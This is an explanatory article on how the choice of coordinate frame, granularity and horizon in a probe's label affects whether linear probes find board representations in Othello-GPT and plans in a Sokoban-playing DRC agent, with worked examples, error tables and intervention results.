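# Choosing what a probe should predict when testing a neural network for planning: coordinate frame, granularity and horizon

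## What a probe predicts and what its label must fix

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activity. Interpretability researchers have used probes to look for grammatical categories in language models and disc positions in a network trained on a board game. They also use them to look for plans. If a probe can predict what a network will do five moves later from its activity at the present move, the network may already have selected that later move.

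A probe's label is the value it learns to predict for each input. "The future" is too vague to be a label, so the researcher has to choose the coordinates that describe the future, how much of it one label covers, and how far ahead the label extends. These choices can determine the result. Linear probes recover the board from an Othello network far better when the label says whose disc is on a square than when it names the disc's colour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how much depends on the definition. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) could read a Sokoban-playing network's future moves well square by square but poorly as a series of numbered steps.

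### How a probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to the activations of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe is meant to take a reading without disturbing what it measures, so training it changes only its own weights.

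A linear probe computes one score, called a logit, for each class it can choose. If $h$ is the list of activations, the logit for class $k$ is

$$l_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{l_k} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$, and the probe predicts the class with the highest one. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class receives a high probability. This is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. In the main network that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A probe that reads one square and chooses among five classes (up, down, left, right, never) therefore needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights; they left out the constant.

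The researcher then tests the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to train it. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of puzzles, where an episode is one attempt at a puzzle from first move to last. Using separate puzzles matters because successive positions in an episode are so alike that a probe could score well by memorising similar positions from its training data.

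One reason to keep a probe small is that a large one may learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns. Given a puzzle, for example, it could solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then reflect its own computation rather than the network's. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports an opposing argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations carry. That argument seems less relevant to planning, where the amount of information is hardly in doubt, because a powerful enough computation could recover everything in the activations from the inputs and the network's fixed weights. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only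 the photograph would help someone standing in front of the lion.

For this reason a probe's score means little until the researcher compares it with a baseline, a score that a probe could reach without the network. The usual baseline here is the score of a second probe of the same kind that sees only the raw input. If the two score equally well, the network's processing has added nothing to what a weighted sum of the raw board already gives. For a probe that reads a single square, Bush and colleagues gave the baseline only that square's contents, as seven numbers, one for each state the square can be in. This baseline is easy to beat, because activations at a square can also carry information from elsewhere on the board. Bush and colleagues also trained probes and baselines on patches of up to 7 × 7 squares, which makes the comparison fairer. Belinkov describes further checks, such as training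 the probe on a copy of the network with random weights, or on shuffled labels that it could only memorise.

### Planning, and the part a probe cannot test

Planning here means forming representations of future actions or their effects and using them to choose the present action. A probe can give evidence only that a network forms such representations, not that it uses them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which looks for planned rhymes in language models, notes that the activations at a line break may encode the rhyme merely because the network has copied information there from the last word of the line, without any later step using it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires both that the network encode a future word in advance and that this encoding influence what comes before the word.

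Bush and colleagues also require an agent (a network that acts in an environment) to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. This would exclude an agent that represents one well-rehearsed route and follows it without evaluating it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, similarly distinguishes between information about the future, the computation that constructs it, and its influence on the choice, and asks for separate evidence of each.

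To test whether the information a probe reads influences behaviour, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the probe's reading predicts. With a linear probe, the researcher can add the weight vector $w_k$ to the activations $h$, which raises the logit for class $k$, and then let the network continue from $h + w_k$. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one, then observed which route the agent took. They used random vectors of similar length for comparison. The label also limits this test, because a researcher can push the network towards "never" at a particular square only if the label has such a class and assigns it square by square.

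### Labels for the present and labels for the future

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player who places a disc flips every opposing disc that lies in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

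*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. A label such as "the disc on this square is black" describes the present board. Anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the moves so far, and it doesn't depend on which network is being studied. The network also had little reason to plan, because its task was to predict legal moves, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that the moves in its training games were sampled uniformly from the legal ones, without any strategy. Othello is still a clear example of how a probe's success can depend on the coordinates of its label.

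Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto goal squares. The version that Bush and colleagues used has an 8 × 8 grid, four boxes and four goal squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free, and the player cannot pull boxes. Pushing a box into a corner can therefore make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the effect becomes apparent, which is why researchers favour Sokoban for studying planning.

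A label such as "the direction in which a box will next leave this square" depends on what the agent will do as well as on the current board. Two agents may push the same box in different directions from the same Sokoban position, in which case each needs its own label. Bush and colleagues call this behaviour dependence and include it in their definition, which makes the label a function of the current board, the square, the earlier boards of the episode and the agent's weights. To assign the labels, the researcher records the agent's activations at every step of an episode and, once the episode ends, labels each position with what happened afterwards. When Bush and colleagues probed the agent at successive stages of its training, they had to collect new episodes for each stage because the agent's behaviour had changed and the old labels no longer applied.

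Their fully trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, and Sokoban involves no chance, so each point in a game leads to exactly one future. A language model that picks its words partly at random has many possible futures from the same point, and the label records only the one that occurred.

A behaviour-dependent label also records what the agent went on to do, which may differ from what it was planning at the time. If the agent switches plans halfway through, a probe that correctly read the first plan is marked wrong. The label also omits any route the agent considered and rejected. Sion's experiments concern these unchosen routes, so they need labels based on the structure of the task instead of the agent's behaviour.

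### One route under four labels

An agent stands on square a1 of a three-by-three grid, facing east. Columns a to c run from west to east, and rows 1 to 3 run from south to north. The agent will walk to a2, b2, c2 and c3 and stop there, so its moves are north, east, east, north. After each move, it faces the direction it just moved. The table shows this future under four labels, before and after the first move.

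| Label | Before the first move | After the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Third move from now, by compass | east | north |
| Third move from now, relative to the way the agent faces now | ahead | ahead |
| For each square, the compass direction in which the agent leaves it on the third move from now | b2: east; other eight: none | c2: north; other eight: none |
| For each square, the compass direction in which the agent next leaves it | a1: north; a2: east; b2: east; c2: north; other five: never | a2: east; b2: east; c2: north; other six: never |

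The two labels that describe the third move with a single value differ in coordinate frame, the reference point from which a label describes the world. Replacing one compass direction for the whole grid with a separate entry for each square changes the granularity, which is how much of the future one label covers. The two square-by-square labels differ in horizon: one looks exactly three moves ahead, and the other records the agent's next exit from each square, however far off it is. The fixed-horizon label shifts along the route with every step the agent takes, whereas the map of next exits changes only at the square the agent has just left.

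Different labels also need different scores. Under the fixed-horizon, square-by-square label, a probe that predicts "none" for every square is right on eight squares in nine, an accuracy of 89%, yet it never identifies a direction. Macro F1 guards against this. For each class, it combines precision $P$ (the share of predictions of that class that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that are predicted correctly) as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, then averages over the classes with equal weight. Over many such routes, this probe has an F1 of 0.94 for "none" and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is about 0.19. Most squares of a Sokoban board are also in a single class, "never", so Bush and colleagues report macro F1 for labels on single squares. They report accuracy for labels such as "the action in three steps", whose classes are more balanced, so the two sets of scores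 are not directly comparable.

### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe for the compass direction of the third move does no better than its baseline, the agent may have no plan. It may also have a plan but store it in other coordinates, at other positions among the activations, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

A simplified version of the grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent faces only north or south, and its third move goes only ahead or back relative to the way it faces now. The agent stores its heading in one activation and the relative direction in another. The third move is north if the agent faces north and will go ahead, or faces south and will go back. A linear probe for "north" adds one amount for the heading and one for the relative direction, and the total must be positive in those two cases and negative in the other two (north with back, south with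 ahead). But each pair of cases uses the same four amounts, so the two totals in one pair have the same sum as the two in the other. They can't be positive in one pair and negative in the other, so no weights get all four cases right. A linear probe with the relative label would read the same plan without error.

Belinkov documents that earlier work often took a low probe score as a sign that the network lacked the property. Sion adopts the opposite principle, that a failed detection is evidence about the particular probe and the cases it was tried on, and does not by itself show that the property is absent. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, a location within it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A null result has the same limits, and it can also come from too little data. *When and Why Do Linear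 Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies probes for social bias, proposes a detectability threshold for deciding when a null result is informative. Shuffled-label controls do not address this, because they test only whether a positive result can be trusted.

More data will not fix a label in the wrong format, though. Researchers must name a property before they can probe for it, and Belinkov concludes that probing is mainly useful to people who already have some expectation of what they will find. For plans, they also need to have some expectation of the format. A researcher who expects numbered steps and tests only for those might report no plan in an agent that keeps a complete map of its next exits.

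## Absolute or relative coordinates

An absolute coordinate frame describes the world in fixed terms, such as black and white or north and south. A relative frame describes it from a changing point of view, such as that of the player whose turn it is or the direction an agent is facing. A person who knows the board and whose turn it is can easily translate between the two, but a linear probe often can't. In the Othello network, linear probes have an error rate of about 25% when they predict whether a piece is black or white, and below 1% when they predict whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

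### Probing for black and white discs

The Othello network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and computes 512 activations per layer after every move. The version most relevant here learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. *Emergent World Representations* reports that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another copy was trained after leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still erred only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games don't explain the low error rate.

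The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, it was wrong on 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Training the network therefore seemed to have added little that a linear probe could use.

A nonlinear probe did far better, with an error as low as 1.7%. It passed the activations through one intermediate layer of units, each of which outputs a weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. On the network with random weights, its error never fell below 25.4%, which suggests that the probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself. The paper concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

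### Probing for mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda traced the failure of the linear probes to their label. While looking at single neurons, he found one in layer 5 that was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player to move. The neuron also seemed to depend on C0 being empty (Nanda numbers rows from zero). C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move for whichever colour is playing.

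Nanda then trained one probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each distinguished black from white almost perfectly. The direction that separated black from white in one probe was nearly the negative of the direction in the other. Each probe also worked on the other's positions once he swapped its black and white outputs, though less well in the corners. He left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made his test somewhat easier than the original.

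Nanda recounts that, before the result was known, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from something simpler that the network stored linearly. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

In a follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg used a single linear probe for all moves and labelled each square mine, yours or empty from the standpoint of the player to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a new network of the same design and compared the two labels on it. The table gives each paper's lowest error across layers.

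| Probe and label | *Emergent World Representations* | *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | not tested |
| Linear; mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The first two papers probed the same network, so the gap between 20.4% and 25.0% probably comes from differences in how the researchers trained or tested their probes. That gap is small compared with the effect of changing the label from absolute to relative. A linear probe with the relative label beat the nonlinear probe with the absolute label.

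Hazineh and colleagues explain that the relative frame suits this network because it predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and Othello's rules for a legal move refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. In the relative frame, one set of computations can therefore serve both players. The network's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, provide further evidence for this explanation that doesn't depend on a probe. Some heads draw only on earlier moves by the player to move, and others only on the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found this division even in a network with a single layer.

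### Why a weighted sum cannot recover colour

Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If $c$ is the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, then

$$c = m \times p.$$

A linear probe that has access to $m$ and $p$ can only form a weighted sum $am + bp$, plus a constant. The four possible cases are these:

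| To move | $p$ | Disc belongs to | $m$ | Colour | $c$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | black | +1 | $a + b$ |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | white | −1 | $-a + b$ |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | white | −1 | $a - b$ |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | black | +1 | $-a - b$ |

If the four cases are equally common, we can find how the weighted sum varies with colour by multiplying the last two entries of each row and adding the results: $(a + b) + (a - b) + (-a + b) + (-a - b) = 0$. The total is zero for any $a$ and $b$, and $c$ also averages zero, so no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ correlates with colour.

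A linear rule can still be somewhat useful without any correlation. The rule "predict black only if $m + p$ is greater than 1" gets three of the four cases right. Ordinary training won't find this rule, because it minimizes a loss on the predicted probabilities rather than the number of wrong answers. At zero weights, the slope of this loss depends only on the correlations, which are all zero. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the trained probe gives black and white a probability of one half each in every case.

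A nonlinear probe has no such trouble. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ stands for $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, then

$$mp = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1,$$

so two intermediate units per square are enough to compute colour. When $m$ and $p$ agree, one of the units outputs 2 and the total is +1; when they differ, both output zero and the total is −1. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this, by combining whether the network was playing White with whether the disc was its own.

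That explanation requires the network to store whose turn it is as well as whose disc is on each square. In a 2025 blog post, Wong found both in a smaller network that plays on a 6 × 6 board. One linear probe distinguished odd from even moves with 100% accuracy in most layers, and another distinguished the opponent's discs from those of the player to move with 99.1% accuracy. Because this is a different network, the results support the explanation for Othello-GPT but don't confirm it.

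The formula also explains Nanda's results with alternate moves. When Black is always to move, $p$ is +1 and colour equals $m$. When White is always to move, colour equals $-m$, so a probe needs the same direction with its sign reversed. Over a full game, a black disc that nobody flips stays black, but its value of $m$ changes sign after every move. A probe trained on all moves has to use one direction for both players' turns, so the opposite signs cancel.

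All this assumes that the network doesn't store colour separately. If a network computed the product in one of its layers and kept the result, a linear probe would succeed with either label. Linear probes for colour score poorly at every layer of Othello-GPT, which is evidence that it doesn't do this, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find.

### Why "empty" survives the wrong frame

A probe in the wrong frame can still score well above chance. An empty square has the same label in both frames because it is empty regardless of whose turn it is, so a probe can identify it equally well in either frame.

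The "empty" class is also unusually easy to predict in Othello. Players never remove a disc, so apart from the four central squares, which start occupied, a square is empty exactly when it is missing from the list of moves. That makes emptiness a weighted sum of the network's inputs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that in Othello-GPT, the three-way probe's "empty" direction separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as soon as the first attention heads had gathered the earlier moves.

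Most of the linear probes' 75% to 80% accuracy on the trained network comes from identifying which squares are empty. *Emergent World Representations* reports that always answering "empty" is wrong on 52.95% of squares, so that is the share of occupied squares. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, an overall error of 26.5%. The linear probe on the network with random weights had an error of 26.7%. On the trained network, the linear probes had errors of 20.4% and 25.0%. If they made no mistakes about empty squares, they got the colour right for only about 61% and 53% of discs.

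Part of the small advantage over a coin toss may come from imbalance in the data. Each move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one of the opponent's. After the opening move, for instance, there are four black discs and one white, with White to move. If no one has to pass, the opponent has at least three more discs than the player to move, summed over any two successive positions. The average of $m$ is therefore slightly negative, and because $m = cp$, colour correlates weakly with $p$. A probe given only whose turn it is could do a little better than chance by guessing the other colour.

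One way to avoid being misled is to score separately whether a square is empty and whose disc is on it, as Wong did. His probe for empty squares reached 99.99% accuracy. His second probe, for disc colour, left out these easy cases and covered only occupied squares, so it would have scored close to 50% if it had learned nothing.

### Changing the board inside the network

Interventions can test the frame without relying on a probe's accuracy. The researchers changed the network's activations so that one disc appeared to have switched sides, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed.

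*Emergent World Representations* describes adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. The average number of errors in the network's predictions fell from 2.23 to 0.22, and from 1.76 to 0.18 on boards that no legal game could produce. Changes based on the linear probes for black and white made the predictions worse.

With the relative label, a much simpler change was enough. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, and the average fell from 2.72 errors to 0.10. The nonlinear method scored 0.12 on the same test. These figures can't be compared with the earlier paper's, because the two papers selected the predicted moves by different rules. To turn a white disc black, the researcher has to add the "mine" direction when Black is to move and the "yours" direction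 when White is, so a single "black" direction would shift the activations the wrong way on every other move.

Even in the right frame, a probe may read information that the network doesn't use. When Hazineh and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time, changes to the middle layers altered the network's predictions, but changes to the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were most accurate there. In single-layer networks, the probe could read about 90% of squares correctly, but interventions did not work. The original network may also have more than one way of finding legal moves. In the second half of a game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the full board right, although changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions.

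### Other rules and other networks

The success of the relative frame doesn't depend on the exact rules of Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game. In one, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In another, captured discs leave the board, so squares can become empty again and checking which squares haven't been played no longer identifies all the empty ones. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant, though less well in early layers and in networks trained on two games at once. In the two-game networks, a probe direction learned from one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own direction. Chawla and colleagues used relative labels throughout, so they didn't retest the absolute frame.

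Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, didn't use labels. They object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's for the same games. After this alignment, the cosine similarity between some pairs reached 97%, where 100% would mean that the activations point in the same direction. This is good evidence that different models learn similar things about the game, but it doesn't show which frame they use, because two models that both stored colour relatively could align just as well as two that both stored it absolutely.

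None of these results is evidence that a network plans, because every label describes the present board or the moves already made. Yuan and Søgaard asked their models for two moves in a row, as a test of longer-range strategy. For models trained from scratch on all the random games, the error rate rose from below 0.1% for one move to between 2.8% and 5.5% for two. But they checked only that the moves were legal, and a model can produce two legal moves without having chosen the second when it produced the first. Othello is still relevant to planning because the same algebra applies to labels for future moves.

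### When changing the frame does no harm

Renaming the classes that a linear probe predicts does not change its accuracy if the renaming follows a fixed rule, such as "mine" always becoming "red" and "theirs" always becoming "blue". Each class keeps the same weights under its new name.

If the new name also depends on something that varies in the data, such as whose turn it is, the probe would need one set of weights when Black is to move and another when White is, but it has only one. A linear probe therefore fails if the data are balanced and the network hasn't also stored the renamed version. If that factor is constant in the training data, as in Nanda's separate probes for Black and White, the renaming is fixed again and does no harm.

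Wong trained probes to read the board as it was before the latest move, with each disc labelled from the previous player's standpoint. These probes were almost as accurate as those for the current board. The previous player's "mine" is always the current player's "theirs", so the two labels are always swapped, which is a harmless change. Relabelling would also be harmless for a board any fixed number of moves ahead, but not if the number varied, because the labels would then be swapped for odd numbers but not for even ones.

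A change in the network's own format can also be harmless. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on standard Othello together with a copy of the game with every square renamed. The probe directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. A single rotation of the activations at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. A probe trained before such a rotation would fail after it, but a new linear probe could learn the rotated directions without losing accuracy.

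For numerical labels, the choice of label can matter even when a fixed rule converts one into the other. A linear probe can adjust for a change of units or a shift of the zero point, but not for a nonlinear change. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe could recover the squared distance exactly but could only approximate the distance itself.

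A researcher who suspects that a particular quantity is causing a mismatch between the label and the network's frame can check with Nanda's method, which is to train a separate linear probe for each value of that quantity and compare the probes' directions. Similar directions mean that the label already fits the network's frame, and reversed directions mean that the two classes swap when the quantity changes. Splitting the data this way leaves each probe with less to learn from, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly when several quantities might matter.

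### Positions and headings on a grid

On a grid, the effect of changing the frame depends on how the network stores positions. Suppose it stores the agent's column as one number, $x_a$, and a box's column as another, $x_b$. The box's position relative to the agent is $d = x_b - x_a$, which is a weighted sum with weights +1 and −1. A linear probe can therefore read the relative position from the absolute ones. It can even name the exact offset if it has a class for each possible value $k$ and computes the logits

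$$l_k = kd - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(k - d)^2,$$

which are highest when $k = d$. The choice of classes still matters. A probe with only two classes, "same column" and "different column", would fail, because "different" covers boxes on both sides of the agent and a weighted sum can put its threshold on only one side.

Many networks store positions as maps, with one activation per square. In the simplest version, called one-hot, the activation for the agent's square is 1 and all the others are 0. A weighted sum can turn this back into a column number by multiplying each activation by the number of its column, so the offset of a single box remains readable. A question about the agent's surroundings is harder. To tell whether there is a wall immediately east of the agent, let $u_s$ be 1 if the agent is on square $s$, and let $v_s$ be 1 if there is a wall on the square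 just east of $s$. The answer is

$$\sum_s u_s v_s,$$

a sum of products. If the agent can be on either of two squares and exactly one of them has a wall to its east, the four cases have the same pattern as the four cases for Othello colours. A linear probe would fail on this label even though the network had a perfect map of the walls and knew where the agent was.

An agent's heading causes the same problem for directions. The heading can be written as a pair $(f_x, f_y)$, with (0, 1) for north and (1, 0) for east. If a box lies $d_x$ squares east and $d_y$ squares north of the agent, it is $d_x f_x + d_y f_y$ squares ahead of the agent and $d_x f_y - d_y f_x$ squares to the agent's right. Each term is a component of the displacement times a component of the heading. If all four headings are equally common wherever the box is, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ each average zero, no weighted sum of the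 displacement and the heading correlates with either distance. If the box were always to the east, a probe could partly predict how far ahead the box is from the heading alone.

For moves, the translation between frames is a renaming that changes with the heading:

| Heading | Ahead | Right | Back | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | north | east | south | west |
| East | east | south | west | north |
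| South | south | west | north | east |
| West | west | north | east | south |

Across the four headings, each relative direction corresponds to each compass direction once. Suppose a network stores its heading and, separately, whether its next move is "ahead", "right", "back" or "left". With balanced data, a linear probe would predict the compass direction of that move no better than chance.

Real agents seldom produce balanced data, which can make the wrong frame look partly right, as the empty squares did in Othello. Suppose an agent goes straight ahead on 70% of its moves. A probe for the compass direction of the next move could score 70% by reading the heading alone, without any information about the agent's choice. A baseline given the heading would reach the same score and reveal the problem. Sokoban avoids the difficulty with headings because the player can move up, down, left or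 right whichever way it last went.

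## One label for the whole plan or one for each location

A route through a Sokoban puzzle can be written as a numbered list of moves (up, up, left) or as a map with an arrow on every square along the way. Probing for the list requires a global label, such as "the action in three steps", which has one value for the whole board, while probing for the map requires a per-location label, which has a separate value for each square. Bush and colleagues tried both on the same agent and concluded that it plans with a map rather than a list. Their evidence for the map is strong, but their evidence against the list is weaker because the two experiments differed in several ways besides the label.

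### An agent laid out like the board

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. It learned from rewards alone: one point for pushing a box onto a goal square, ten for finishing the puzzle, and a small penalty for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of puzzles it had never seen.

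A DRC carries activations from one step of the game to the next in a memory called the cell state. Each of this agent's three layers has a cell state, an 8 × 8 grid with one position for each square of the board and 32 numbers at each position. A layer updates each position using mainly that position and the eight around it, with the same weights everywhere. It also receives a summary of the whole grid, which lets information travel quickly between distant squares. The agent runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

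This layout suggests that the agent might store information about a square at the matching position of the cell state. The design doesn't force it to, since the 32 numbers for one corner could encode information about the opposite corner, so Bush and colleagues treated the match as a hypothesis to test. The match affects the choice of label because a small probe can read a per-location label only if the researcher knows where to look for each square. Bush and colleagues note that the probe would have to read a whole layer in a network without such a grid.

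### Probing for the map

Bush and colleagues defined two per-location labels. Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto a square. Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label has five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER, which means the event won't happen again before the episode ends. A direction may refer to the next move or to one near the end of the episode.

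The 3,000 training episodes contained about 106,600 board positions, and the 1,000 test episodes about 25,700. For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained a probe with 160 weights that read the 32 numbers at a single square after the third tick. They applied the same weights to every square and repeated the training from five random starting points. The table gives the average F1 score for each class, with the macro F1 in the bottom row.

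| Class | Agent: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline | Box: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| UP | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| DOWN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| LEFT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
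| RIGHT | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The baseline's scores are odd because its input is a single square and it can give only one answer for each state of that square. It seems to have predicted RIGHT for squares with a box still to be moved and NEVER for nearly everything else. The two labels agree on squares with a box still to be moved, because the agent pushes the box off by stepping onto the square, and the baseline's precision for RIGHT is 27% for both labels. Its NEVER predictions were correct 83% of the time for the agent's movements and 93% for the boxes. The scores for the four directions are therefore a better comparison, and the probes on the agent's activations score much higher on them.

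When Bush and colleagues widened the input to a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline's macro F1 for Box Push Direction rose from 0.25 to 0.52, while the best probe on the agent's activations rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. For Agent Approach Direction, the baseline rose from 0.23 to 0.46 and the best probe from 0.86 to 0.90. The pattern held for 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches. If the agent had spread each arrow over several neighbouring positions, probes on its activations should have gained much more from the wider input. Their small gains suggest that the agent represents each arrow mostly at its own square.

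Bush and colleagues found similar maps in two DRCs of other shapes and in a ResNet, which carries nothing over from one step to the next. In a DRC with nine layers, only some of the later layers had a clear map. But all these networks keep an 8 × 8 grid throughout most of their processing, so these results don't show how a network without one would store a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) adds support from an analysis of a Sokoban network's weights, which found activations that represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular location.

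A map also suits the way the agent seems to build its plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each episode and read the map after each of the 15 ticks. The map became more accurate over the 15 ticks. In individual puzzles, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the goal squares, often several at once. An agent that works backward can draw the last few arrows of a route before it has found the beginning. Those moves would not yet have numbers in a numbered list, because each number depends on how many moves come before it.

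### Changing the map

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map by trying to steer it off a short route and onto a long one. In 25 puzzles, the routes were paths for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in another 25 they were routes for one box. The researchers rotated and reflected these puzzles to make 200 of each type. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after the intervention.

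| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, and their results for the agent's path varied between sets of vectors, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Perhaps any sufficiently strong disturbance of the short path can make the agent take the long one. The vectors for NEVER along the short route certainly accounted for much of the success. When Bush and colleagues left them out, the success rate fell, far more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

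Another set of 200 puzzles tested whether editing the map could help the agent, rather than make it take a worse route. The agent starts near a box that it can push straight onto a goal square, but doing so blocks a corridor that it needs to enter later. The agent normally failed all 200, although it solved most of them when it had extra steps to compute before moving. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that marked a push moving the box out of the way, could also lead it to the solution. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the map and that the labels describe the map well enough to edit it.

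A probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to how well an edit there will work. The probes for Box Push Direction were most accurate at layer 2, but edits to the box's route worked best at layer 3. In the corridor puzzles, editing the box's arrow at layer 2 worked no better than adding random vectors, even though the probe predicted box arrows there with a macro F1 of 0.93.

### Probing for the list

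Bush and colleagues then considered the hypothesis that the agent decides in advance which action to take at each future step. They trained separate probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. Because this label isn't tied to a particular square, each probe took an entire layer as input, which has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. With five possible actions (the four moves and standing still), each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a single-square probe. The baseline took the whole board as input.

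The probes on the agent's activations were more accurate than the baseline, but not by much. Bush and colleagues suggest that even this advantage came from the map, since its arrows carry some information about the coming moves. They write that they have "falsified the hypothesis that the agent plans by directly forming planned sequences of actions", and qualify the claim with "according to our methodology".

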